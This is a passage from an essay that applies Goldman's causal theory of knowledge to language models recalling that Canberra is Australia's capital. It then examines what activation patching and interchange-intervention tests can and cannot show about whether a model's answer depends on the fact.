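Goldman calls this Pattern 1. He treats the whole chain as causal without deciding whether inference is a causal process, though he is inclined to think it is. In a second version of the story, a man removes all the lava after the eruption. A century later another man, who has never heard of the eruption, spreads new lava to make it look as if there had been one. The person who finds this lava has the same evidence as before and draws the same true conclusion, but doesn't know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption didn't cause the lava to be there.

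It is tempting to sum this up by saying that a known fact must cause the belief in it. Goldman says that this would clearly be wrong. If people can know on Sunday that a friend will go downtown on Monday, the requirement would have Monday's trip causing Sunday's belief. What connects the two is the friend's intention, which leads him both to announce the trip and to make it. Goldman's other example concerns the past. He knows that smoke rose from his chimney last night because he remembers the fire in his fireplace and infers the smoke from it:

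*smoke ← fire → belief in the fire ⇢ belief in the smoke*

This is Pattern 2, in which the fact and the belief have a common cause. The link from that cause to the fact matters as well as the link to the belief. Suppose the friend changes his mind about going downtown, but kidnappers take him there on Monday anyway. Sunday's belief is then true by luck, because his intention did not cause him to be there.

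### Getting the chain right

Even an unbroken chain is not enough when the belief rests on inference. The believer must also reconstruct the chain's important links correctly. In Goldman's example, a reporter accurately reports an event he saw, but a printing error inserts the word "not", which makes the printed story false. A hurried reader misses the "not" and believes the truth. A continuous chain runs from the event to his belief, but he doesn't know that the event happened, because he wrongly thinks the newspaper printed what the reporter wrote. The inferences must also be warranted, so guessing the chain correctly is not enough.

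Reconstruction doesn't have to cover every detail. If it did, people who don't know the physics of ink couldn't learn anything from a newspaper. But Goldman admits that it is hard to say which links are important, and that these vary a lot from case to case.

This demand is supposed to deal with deviant causal chains, which lead from a fact to a belief in it by a route too strange to give knowledge. The philosopher Selim Berker gives an example in a seminar handout, *Meeting 11* (2021). A man falls down the stairs and hits his head. The blow scrambles his brain and gives him wild beliefs, including the belief that he has just hit his head. The fact caused the belief, but he doesn't know it on that basis. Berker replies on Goldman's behalf that deviant chains contain important links that the believer has not reconstructed. In this case, the man has no idea that his belief came from a scrambled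 brain.

That is right, but people who see a wall in front of them haven't reconstructed anything either. Goldman explicitly says they needn't know what happens in their sense organs or brains. The two cases differ because seeing is on his list of appropriate processes and having one's brain scrambled is not. So the demand for reconstruction rules out the blow to the head only after we have decided that the belief didn't come from anything like perception.

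The reconstruction requirement matters more in Pattern 2. The Big Bang is presumably a common cause of almost every fact and almost every belief, so without a further restriction nearly any true belief would count as knowledge under Pattern 2. Berker points out that hardly anyone has reconstructed even a small part of the chain from the Big Bang to what they believe.

It is hard to decide how much of the causal chain a person has to get right. *Gettiering Goldman* (Stalkfleet 2011) describes a case in which Jack e-mails Renee that he will be downtown on Sunday. Terrorists who plan to kidnap the President downtown that day intercept the e-mail. Because Jack is a trained government agent, they seize him first and take him to their base, which also happens to be downtown. The e-mail caused both Renee's belief and Jack's being downtown, but she doesn't seem to know that he will be there. Goldman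 could reply that she is wrong about an important link, because she expects him to go of his own accord. But suppose that Jack then escapes and has lunch downtown as he originally planned. Now Renee does seem to know, although she is just as wrong about how he got there. Goldman has no rule that separates the two versions.

### Does the fact have to produce the belief?

Perception and memory fit production well. Light travels from the vase to the eye, and something in the brain carries a belief from one day to the next. Goldman also asks for a "continuous causal chain" between the eruption and the belief that it happened, which is close to Hall's thesis of Locality. But Goldman's official account of "cause" is looser. One state causes another if, together with other states or events, it "leads to" or "results in" the other.

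A footnote gives a better clue to what Goldman means by "cause". A man believes that there is a lake in a certain place, for reasons that have nothing to do with any lake. He goes there and sees it. Goldman says that the lake now becomes a cause of his belief, and compares it to a fifth leg slid under a table already standing firmly on four. The new leg helps to hold the table up, even though the table would stand without it. Since this is a case of overdetermination, Goldman can't have meant simple dependence by "cause".

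Pattern 2 is the obstacle to calling Goldman's theory a production theory. Hall applies his definition of production to two effects of a common cause and finds that neither helps to produce the other. Neither effect depends on the other either, as long as we don't reason backwards from effect to cause. If the smoke had somehow failed to rise, the fire would still have been burning and Goldman would still have believed that there was smoke. The fire may well produce both the smoke and the belief, but neither of these produces the other. "The fact must produce the belief" is therefore too strong a summary of the theory. At most, Goldman requires that links of production connect the fact and the belief, perhaps through something earlier.

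Some later philosophers read the connection as a kind of difference-making instead. De Grefte and Gebharter (2021), for example, start from Woodward's interventionism in *The causal theory of knowledge revisited*. For them, a fact is an actual cause of a belief if intervening on the fact would change the belief along at least one route between them, with the belief's other direct causes held at their actual values. They keep Pattern 2 by also allowing cases where the fact and the belief share a common cause. This kind of difference-making is weaker than dependence because it tests one route at a time, and it handles ordinary perception without mentioning production.

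It doesn't handle the fifth leg. If we hold four legs in place and remove the fifth, the table stays up, so by this definition the fifth leg is not a cause. (De Grefte and Gebharter acknowledge that their simple definition has problems with overdetermination and preemption, and they refer readers to Halpern and Pearl for a more sophisticated one.)

The disagreement affects who counts as knowing something. *A Makeover of the Pure Causal Theory of Knowledge* applies a similar definition, from Hitchcock, to a father who believes out of faith that his son is innocent of a crime, and who is then also convinced by conclusive proof in court. If the son had been guilty, the father would still have believed him innocent out of faith. On the paper's account, if the father's belief now rests on the proof alone, with faith as a backup, then the son's innocence causes the belief and the father knows.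 If faith and proof both sustain the belief, the innocence is not a cause and he doesn't know.

But in the second version the father is in the same position as the man at the lake, so Goldman's footnote implies that the son's innocence *is* a cause of the father's belief. It is hard to see why the father should lack knowledge if the man at the lake has it. On this point the 1967 theory seems more plausible than the revised version.

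### General facts

Many of the facts people know couldn't cause a belief in the ordinary way. A particular person's death can affect someone who witnesses it, but the fact that all humans are mortal doesn't seem to affect anyone. Goldman deals with this by allowing logical links in the causal chain between a fact and a belief. His principle is that if x is logically related to y, and y is a cause of z, then x is a cause of z. For example, the fact that George is mortal is a cause of someone's belief that he is, and the same goes for John and Oscar. The person then infers from these beliefs that all humans are mortal. The fact that all humans are mortal is logically related to the facts about George, John and Oscar, so it also counts as a cause of the inferred belief.

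Berker shows that this principle is far too generous. "Logically related" has to mean "entails" in some of Goldman's cases (if all humans are mortal, then so is George) and "is entailed by" in others (if Ellie is in the room and owns a dog, then someone in the room owns a dog). Neither reading works:

- Suppose x need only entail y. "I dropped the chalk, and there are infinitely many primes" entails "I dropped the chalk". Dropping the chalk caused it to break. So the combined fact, primes included, caused the chalk to break.
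- Suppose y need only entail x. Call the piece of chalk Chalky. "I dropped Chalky" entails that there is a set with Chalky as its only member. So the existence of this set caused Chalky to break.

Each example can be turned against the theory of knowledge as well. Nobody learns that there are infinitely many primes by dropping chalk.

Berker repairs the theory by replacing logical relations with grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died, and Socrates died because he drank hemlock. Only the second "because" is causal. Her being a widow consists in his having died, with no further process by which his death brought it about. Berker allows both kinds of "because" in the chain and calls the result the "becausal" theory. Knowing that someone in the room owns a dog then fits Pattern 2. Ellie's being there and owning a dog grounds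 the general fact and also causes the beliefs from which one infers that fact. The case of the primes no longer fits, because dropping chalk doesn't make it the case that there are infinitely many of them.

Bernecker, in *On the Metaphysics of Knowledge*, makes a similar allowance: a person's reasons must refer to something that is identical with, causally related to, or grounded in whatever makes the belief true. Berker's version is still current, and Berker's CV (2025) lists an October 2024 talk on it. It also has the same gap as Goldman's original theory. Inferring an eruption from lava requires background beliefs about how lava forms. These presumably have to be knowledge themselves, and neither theory fully explains how anyone acquires the first of them.

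### Goldman's retreat and two defences

Goldman gave up the theory in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976), where he dropped the requirement of a causal connection between fact and belief and instead required that the process behind the belief be reliable. His old analysis could not explain why a man who happens to look at the one real barn among many convincing fakes doesn't know that it is a barn. According to Berker, almost no epistemologists now defend causal theories, although arguments in the philosophy of mathematics and ethics still often rely on them.

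There are exceptions. Sullivan (1994), in *Goldman's early causal theory of knowledge*, argues that the theory is much more defensible than Goldman or his critics recognised and can escape many of the published objections. De Grefte and Gebharter address the barn problem by adding that the causation must not be lucky. A fact causes a belief luckily if, under most small variations of the circumstances, a different state of affairs would have caused the same belief. In the barn case, a fake barn could easily have caused it.

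They contrast this with a reader who happens to find a reliable encyclopedia and learns from it that the Second World War ended in 1945. She was lucky to find the book, but she knows when the war ended because the causation is not lucky. If the war had ended in 1946, that would not have caused her to believe that it ended in 1945. Their amendment concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, so it would add a kind of difference-making to the theory even if the original connection were one of production.

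### Canberra again

A model that recalls Canberra as the capital of Australia fits Pattern 1 fairly well, because a causal chain runs from the fact through the training text and the weights to the answer. Goldman describes a similar chain in human testimony, in which a fact causes a witness to believe it, the belief causes the witness to assert it, and the assertion reaches a hearer.

One might object that being a capital is a legal status, which can't cause anything. If so, Berker's version offers a form of Pattern 2, in which political decisions made Canberra the capital and also led people to write about it. Facts about the future fit Pattern 2 more clearly. If a model answers that the 2028 Olympics will be in Los Angeles, the decision to hold them there is a cause of both the answer and, if all goes to plan, the Games.

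The copied answer is harder to exclude than it first seemed. Australians built Canberra to be their capital, so the decision that made it the capital also explains why there is a city there with a cheap hall to rent. The fact and the copied answer therefore have a common cause, even though the conference organisers never considered whether Canberra was the capital. Demanding only a causal connection would not exclude this answer. As with the Big Bang, the demand for correct reconstruction has to exclude it.

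But then the recalled answer must meet the same demand, and it isn't clear how it could. A human who hears a claim infers that the speaker believes it, and from this that the claim is true. Ordinary training on text involves no such inference, and a model can memorize invented facts as well as true ones.

Goldman allows that people can still know a fact after forgetting their reasons for believing it. In his example, he read in an encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809, and he still knows the date but no longer remembers the encyclopedia. A model that can't tell where it learned about Canberra looks similar. However, Goldman once made a warranted inference from what the encyclopedia said, and memory has preserved the resulting knowledge. The model may never have made such an inference.

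Another option is to add training on text to the open list as an appropriate process that, like perception, needs no reconstruction. Some limits would still be necessary. Suppose a misprinted web page denied that Canberra was the capital, and a faulty data-cleaning program happened to delete the "not". A model that learned the capital from this page would be in much the same position as the hurried newspaper reader. Goldman sets such limits by comparing a process with clear cases of knowledge, but there are no agreed clear cases for language models.

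A model probably comes closest to reconstructing the causal chain from fact to belief when it reasons in writing about a source in its prompt. It might note that a page comes from the Australian government, that governments rarely get their own capitals wrong, and that Canberra is therefore the capital. If those steps really lead to the answer, they retrace much of the chain. This wouldn't help with an answer that the model simply recalls.

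Goldman warns that he is stating what knowledge is, not how to detect it, and that it may sometimes be impossible to find out whether someone really remembers a fact. The fifth table leg shows how this could affect an experiment. Suppose recall and copying both contribute to the answer "Canberra", and each would have been enough alone. A researcher who removes the recalled information will still get "Canberra", just as the table still stands without its fifth leg. On Goldman's understanding of causes, she can't rule out that the recalled information was a cause of the original answer.

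## What patching and interchange tests measure

The conclusions a researcher can draw from patching a state depend on what she replaces it with, what she lets change as a result, and which two runs she compares.

### How a patching test works

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, uses two prompts. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To test whether a particular internal state carries the information that separates the two answers, a researcher does the following:

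1. She runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the original run) and records a score. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw number, called a logit. A common score is the difference between two logits, here that of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".
2. She runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source run) and saves the internal state at one layer and one token.
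3. She starts the Colosseum prompt again and, at the same layer and token, replaces the state with the saved one.
4. She lets the later layers run as usual, so that everything downstream responds to the replacement.
5. She records the new score and subtracts the old one.

The result of the subtraction is the indirect effect of that state:

*indirect effect = patched score − unpatched score*

It is "indirect" because changing the whole prompt from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower affects the answer along many routes, and the patch isolates the part of the effect that passes through one state. (Some researchers subtract the other way round, so a positive number in one paper can be a negative number in another.)

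A network does the same arithmetic every time it runs on the same input, so a patch that replaces nothing should leave the output unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) confirmed that such a patch reproduces the original probability exactly. Any difference after a patch that does replace something therefore comes from the patch.

Besides states from another prompt, researchers use zeros, random noise, or the average state over a sample of ordinary text as replacements (Mueller 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*). In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report an argument for using real prompts: each part then takes only values that it would take on some input. They also point out that the choice of source prompt largely determines what the experiment tests. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary".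 If the source prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name in general.

### Removing and restoring

According to *PatchLens*, if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. This doesn't follow, as a small constructed network shows. Let R be 1 if the network recalls that Canberra is the capital and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be 1 if it picks up the name "Canberra" from earlier in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A backup, B, turns on only when there is a name to copy and recall has failed:

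*B = C(1 − R)*

The score is

*m = 4R + 4B − 2*

and the network answers "Canberra" if m is above 0. On the conference prompt, both R and C are 1. On a prompt that mentions neither Australia nor Canberra, both are 0.

| Run | R | C | B | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | "Canberra" |
| Same, with R set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | "Canberra" |
| Same, with R set to 0 and B held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | something else |
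| Unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | something else |
| Same, with R set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | "Canberra" |

Setting R to 0 in the conference run activates the backup, and the score stays at 2. The indirect effect of removing recall is therefore 2 − 2 = 0, as expected in a case of preemption. But setting R to 1 in the unrelated run raises the score from −2 to 2, so the indirect effect of restoring recall is 4. Both measurements are correct. They differ because only the conference run has a name to copy.

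Researchers call the first procedure noising, because it puts a state from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, and the second denoising. The two procedures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a different network needed both recall (R) and a name in the prompt (C), and its score was 4RC − 2. Removing R from a run with R = C = 1 would lower the score by 4, but restoring R to a run with R = C = 0 would not change it, because C would still be missing.

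For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several tests rather than relying on any single one. Restoring a state should bring the behaviour back, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and both results should hold on prompts that were not used to find the state. This is good advice, but the constructed network would fail the removal test even though recall drives its answer on the conference prompt.

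Running both tests also doesn't distinguish recall from copying in this network. Setting C to 0 in the conference run leaves B at 0 and the score at 2. Setting C to 1 in the unrelated run turns B on and raises the score to 2. Copying therefore gets the same two indirect effects as recall, 0 and 4, although the backup was off when the network answered the conference prompt.

The third row of the table does separate them. If the researcher holds B at 0, its value in the original run, removing R lowers the score to −2, but removing C leaves it at 2. Halpern and Pearl proposed this kind of test for the two rocks. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies a later version of the test to neural networks. In that version, a researcher may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The researcher needs to know which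 variables to hold, which is easy with one backup and much harder in a model with thousands of parts.

### A part's own effect and its interactions

The gap between removing and restoring has an exact size. Putting the formula for B into the formula for m gives

*m = 4R + 4C − 4RC − 2*

The term −4RC is an interaction, meaning the effect of one part depends on the state of another. Without this term, R would add 4 to the score whatever the value of C, and the two tests would agree.

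Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same thing happens in real language models. They count effects as positive when a part helps the model towards the right answer. Restoring a part in a corrupted run then measures what they treat as the part's own effect. Removing it from a normal run measures that effect plus an interaction with everything that bypasses the part:

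*effect of removing = own effect + interaction*

For R in the constructed network this gives 0 = 4 − 4.

They measured these quantities in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They made 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the normal prompt repeated one of the names and the corrupted prompt repeated none, so it gave no clue about who received the apple. The score was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

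One head, L9H9, copies the right name to the end of the sentence. It had the largest own effect of all 144 heads, +2.575, but its interaction was −2.281. Removing it therefore lowered the score by only 0.294, which would rank it twelfth by removal. By contrast, the heads that detect a repeated name contributed almost entirely through interactions. Their own effects were close to zero because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect, so restoring one of these heads there achieves nothing.

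Agreement between the two rankings varied greatly with the prompts. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when no name was repeated. On the same task in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. It was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years, and 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural.

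An interaction between a part and its surroundings can be large only if changing the prompt changes both a lot and the later layers do more than add their contributions together. Patches between nearly identical prompts are therefore the safest to interpret, but they reveal less. For example, when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, a ranking by removal would have left out all four induction heads. One of those heads ranked second when the corrupted prompt repeated no name.

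Interactions also occur between groups of heads. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task, the set of parts that carries it out. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of these 26 heads with those from the corrupted prompts, the score fell by 4.75 on average. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads also lowered the score less in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so the difference isn't just a product of averaging. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 if the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 if the circuit's outputs had already been replaced, so whether those heads help depends on the state of the circuit.

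The phrase "own effect" can mislead, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure it while the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt, which is just one context among others. (The terminology is also unsettled, since Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect fits what they call the pure indirect effect.) In the constructed network, recall adds 4 to the score when there is nothing to copy and 0 when there is, and neither number is more recall's own effect than the other. The split is still useful, because a large interaction shows that the researcher's result depends on the state of the rest of the network.

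### States that never occur naturally

No prompt could put the network into the state shown in the most informative row of the table, where C is 1, R is 0 and B is held at 0. The backup always turns on when there is a name to copy and recall has failed. The researcher learns what recall contributes by creating this state artificially.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often interventions produce states that don't occur naturally, and when this matters. Using values from real prompts doesn't prevent the problem, because values that occur naturally on their own may not occur together. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and naturally occurring states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A patch that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second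 number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

They also examined three common methods in practice. One adds the average difference between two kinds of state, another rebuilds a state from a learned dictionary of features, and the third swaps a learned portion of a state between prompts. In all three, the patched states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

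Some of these differences are harmless because the later layers don't respond to them, so the answer is the same as it would have been without them. Others can mislead, and Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. The network adds up the outputs of three units and classifies the input as A if the total is above 0 and as B otherwise. It has four natural states. The two A states give totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two B states give 0. The third unit outputs 0 in all four.

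A researcher takes the average difference between the A states and the B states and adds it to each B state. Both answers change to A, as she predicted. One changes because of the first unit, which one of the natural A states also uses. The other changes only because the third unit turns on and contributes the whole total of 0.5. The network never reaches A this way on natural inputs, and she couldn't tell from the answers alone that it had done so here.

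A patch can also have effects that appear only later. In an extension of the same network, a patched state gave the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gave a third, unrelated answer that the unpatched network would not have given.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls patched states towards natural states with the same meaning. On artificial data, the distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer rose only from 99.7% to 99.9%. So swaps can succeed almost every time even when patched states are more than four times as far from natural ones as they need to be. The penalty also brought patched states closer to natural ones in a seven-billion-parameter language model, without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a smaller distance doesn't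 rule out the possibility that patching has activated a silent part.

This is a further reason not to assume that the original run worked the same way as the patched one, though it does not show that a typical patching result is wrong.

### Interchange interventions

The patching test described so far shows that a state matters to the answer. An interchange intervention tests the more specific claim that the state plays the role of a named variable in a simpler causal model. The researcher writes down the simpler model, makes the same swap in it and in the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer.

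*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example with multiple-choice questions. One prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the right answer is "C". Another prompt has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its right answer is the fourth, "D". The simpler causal model first finds the position of the right option, then outputs the label at that position.

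Suppose we take the position from the second prompt, "fourth", and put it into the simpler model's run on the coconut prompt. The fourth label in the coconut prompt is A, so the simpler model predicts "A", which was not the answer to either prompt. If we swap the corresponding state in the network and get "A", we have good evidence that the state carries a position. If we get "D", the state probably carries the answer itself.

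Interchange accuracy is the share of tested pairs on which this works:

*accuracy = pairs where the patched network gives the predicted answer ÷ all pairs tested*

Each pair consists of a source prompt, which supplies the state, and a base prompt, which receives it. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that high accuracy supports the proposed match on the pairs tested, but doesn't by itself establish that the simpler model describes the network exactly.

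One reason for caution is that researchers often don't know in advance where the variable is. They train a search procedure to find a part of the state that gives the predicted answers when swapped, then measure accuracy on new pairs. If the search can transform the states in arbitrarily complex ways, it may succeed for almost any simpler model. Muratore and Mathis therefore restrict their search to linear transformations.

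The other reason is that accuracy depends only on final answers and, as Muratore and Mathis point out, not on the inner workings of the simpler model. For example, a simpler model of the constructed network might give the answer "Canberra" if R is 1 or C is 1, with no backup. The four possible inputs make sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, and this model predicts the network's answer on all sixteen, whether one swaps R or C. A simpler model can therefore get a perfect score even if it is wrong about how the two parts are related.

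In a cruder model, the answer is "Canberra" only if R is 1. When one swaps R, this model is right on twelve of the sixteen pairs, an accuracy of 75%. It fails on the other four, where the source has no recall and the base has a name to copy. On inputs without a name to copy, it is always right. The 75% therefore reflects consistent failure on one kind of swap, not occasional errors across all inputs.

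Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this observation into a method. Two inputs count as consistent if, for every variable in the simpler model, swapping in both directions gives the predicted answers. The researchers draw a graph with a line between each consistent pair and look for large groups in which every input is connected to every other. The simpler model holds exactly on such a group. In their experiments, they accepted groups in which at least 98% of pairs were consistent, because a few failed swaps could otherwise break up a group that was sound overall.

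The method was first tried on GPT-2 small, trained to judge whether statements of the form "(p and q) or r" were true. A state partway through the network seemed to encode the final answer, with an accuracy of 78%. The method found a large group of inputs on which this held. In nearly all of them "p and q" was false, which makes the final answer the same as r. The state encoded only r, and the 78% came from cases in which encoding r instead of the final answer made no difference.

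In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short descriptions, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the position of the right description. Only 24% of pairs were consistent with this. The hypothesis worked well when the question was about one of the first three descriptions or the last, but failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used features of the model's internal states could then pick out new prompts on which swaps succeeded 98% of the time, so a researcher can say beforehand which prompts the hypothesis covers.

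The third experiment is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for a state in Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language people speak in a given city. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are uninformative because the language doesn't vary within either group. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so a patch with no effect would pass too. Li and colleagues conclude that the state separates a few large languages and doesn't carry language in general.

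### One answer or an average of many

Much of the evidence about language models concerns averages. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, describes computing each attention head's indirect effect for individual prompts and then averaging over whole datasets. This is a sensible way to find out which parts usually matter for a kind of task, but whether a model was lucky in answering "Canberra" is a question about a single answer.

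Suppose that in the constructed network recall works on every prompt, and half of the prompts also contain a name to copy. Removing recall changes the score by 0 on that half and by −4 on the other half. The average effect is −2, which is not the effect on any individual prompt. A researcher who knew only the average would conclude that recall makes a moderate difference, even though it makes none on the conference prompt.

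Real models vary in a similar way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact indirect effects for the connections between parts of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts for the same task was often about half its average effect. Circuits that researchers build from such averages therefore vary too. When Méloux and colleagues rebuilt circuits from resampled data, using a fast approximation to the exact effects, two circuits for the same task shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the more hopeful finding that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation. It also cites earlier work in which the circuit for the Mary and John task failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

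Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the distinction using Pearl's three levels of causal claim. The lowest level covers what goes together with what, the middle covers what happens on average if we intervene, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the evidence supported. Results from patching, which they place at the middle level, often appeared with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". They don't accuse the papers of being wrong, and attribute much of the gap to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field.

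Joshi and colleagues also hold that claims at the highest level remain largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims of this kind. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with only one state replaced, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug. Méloux and colleagues note that the indirect effect is exactly computable for a fixed pair of prompts. Joshi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that such a claim has to specify what is held fixed. For example, "Without recall, the answer would have been different" is false of the constructed network if the backup can respond, and true if it can't.

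A claim about a patching effect must also specify the replacement and the score, because every such effect is relative to both, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) states. Interchange accuracy measures how often predictions of this specific kind come true across the tested pairs. For the Canberra prompt and a source prompt about France, a pass supports exactly this claim: "When the model processes this prompt, replacing its state at this layer and token with its state from that prompt about France, and letting everything downstream respond, changes its answer from 'Canberra' to 'Paris', as predicted."

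## Whether passing a test shows that the fact makes a difference to the answer

When a patch changes a model's answer, the researcher has learned something about a state and an answer, both of them inside a computer. Getting from there to the capital of Australia takes an argument:

1. **Fact to state.** The internal state depends on the fact. If Canberra were not the capital, the model would be in a different state when it processed the prompt.
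2. **State to answer.** The answer depends on the internal state. If the state were different, the answer would be different.
3. **Conclusion.** So the answer depends on the fact.

A patching test checks only whether the answer depends on the model's internal state, so the researcher needs other evidence that the state depends on the fact. Even if both dependences hold, the answer might not depend on the fact, because dependence is not always transitive, as the case of the hiker and the boulder shows.

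### When dependence chains

Halpern worked out conditions under which dependence does carry over from one end of a chain to the other, and Mueller applies them to neural networks. (Halpern himself points out in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that causation is not transitive on the definition he shares with Pearl.) Let *A*, *B* and *C* be three variables with actual values *a*₁, *b*₁ and *c*₁ and alternative values *a*₂, *b*₂ and *c*₂. Then *C* depends on *A* if all of the following hold:

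- If *A* = *a*₁, then *B* = *b*₁.
- If *B* = *b*₁, then *C* = *c*₁.
- *c*₁ and *c*₂ are different.
- If *A* = *a*₂, then *B* = *b*₂.
- If *A* = *a*₂ and *B* = *b*₂, then *C* = *c*₂.

The boulder case violates the last of these. With no boulder (*a*₂), the hiker stays upright (*b*₂). The chain holds only if this combination is fatal (*c*₂), but it isn't, because staying upright kills the hiker only when a boulder is in the air (*a*₁ with *b*₂).

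A patching test examines that mixed combination, because the researcher changes only the state and leaves the world, the training and the weights as they are. For the Canberra answer, the last condition concerns a situation in which Melbourne is the capital *and* the model is in the state that would then have arisen. In that situation, the layers that turn the state into an answer would also have been trained differently. They would probably produce "Melbourne", since training would have rewarded that answer, but a test that uses the actual layers can't show this.

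Mueller also reports a shorter pair of conditions that are sufficient but not necessary: *A* can bring about every value of *B*, and every causal path from *A* to *C* runs through *B*, which makes *B* a bottleneck. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads are often bottlenecks, because so many parallel paths bypass them, but suggests that the whole set of numbers leaving a layer might be one. That set is not a bottleneck for a fact learned in training, because the fact also shaped the weights of later layers and can affect the answer through them.

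### Vienna is not Melbourne

Halpern's conditions also require a researcher to patch in the state that would have arisen if the fact had been different. Suppose she instead uses a state from a prompt about Austria, and the answer changes to "Vienna". She has shown what this model, with its actual training, does with its state for Austria, but not what state it would have been in when asked about Australia if Melbourne had been the capital.

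A model can pass the test even when the fact makes no difference to its answer. For example, a model might compare the capital it recalls with any city named in the prompt. If the two are different cities in the same country, it answers with the city from the prompt, and otherwise with the one it recalled. On the conference prompt, patching in the Austrian state changes the answer to "Vienna", so the test succeeds. But if Melbourne had been the capital, the model would have recalled "Melbourne" and still answered "Canberra", because the prompt names Canberra. The state depends on the fact, and some changes to the state would change the answer, but this change to the fact would not. The example is contrived but not far-fetched, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that real models often follow the prompt over what they have memorized.

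A more careful researcher would patch in a state for Melbourne, perhaps from a prompt about the capital of Victoria. That would expose the contrived model. But the researcher would still be guessing what a different training run would have produced, and the only way to check is to do the training.

### Two almanacs

Even a perfect choice of replacement would not show that the fact makes a difference to the model's state. Suppose a publisher compiles an almanac of capitals and checks every entry with the government concerned. A man who knows no geography writes a list of capitals by guessing, and by coincidence it matches the almanac word for word. Two laboratories each train a model, one on the almanac and one on the guesser's list, using the same program, starting weights and order of examples. Because the training texts are identical, the trained models have identical weights.

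The weights and the prompt determine everything a researcher can measure inside a model. The model trained on the almanac and the model trained on the guesser's text have the same weights, so every patch and interchange intervention gives the same result on both when the prompt is the same. But if Melbourne had been the capital, the almanac would have listed Melbourne, and the model trained on it would have answered "Melbourne". The guesser would still have written "Canberra", and the model trained on his text would still have repeated it. Only the first model's answer depends on the fact, so no internal test, or combination of them, can show whether an answer does.

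Nobody guesses two hundred capitals correctly, so a model that gets them all right almost certainly learned them from a text that depends on the facts. This is a good reason to believe that the states of real models often depend on the facts, but the evidence is the score, together with what we know about how people write almanacs, and patching adds nothing to it. The argument also doesn't need a coincidence as large as two hundred lucky guesses. Suppose the second list is also careful, except that its compiler couldn't find out the capital of Australia and picked one of eight cities at random. He has one chance in eight of writing "Canberra". If he does, the lists match again, and the model trained on his list has one lucky answer among its two hundred.

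Appealing to a model's history to explain what its states represent doesn't obviously help. Beckmann and Queloz describe a view on which a state has the function of representing something because training selected it for that role. History matters on this view, but both models had the same training on the same words. Their histories differ only in how the words came to be written.

A patching test covers only the last link, from the model's internal state to its answer, and most researchers can fairly be read as claiming no more than this. A passed test can therefore rule out, at most, luck that arises inside the model, such as copying a convenient name, but not luck in the training text. Showing that the answer depends on the fact about Australia also requires evidence about the history of that text, and a reason to think that dependence at each link makes the answer depend on the fact.

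### Truth or recall

The argument would be less worrying in practice if models had an internal mark of truth that researchers could look for. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that researchers would mostly find a mark of recall instead.

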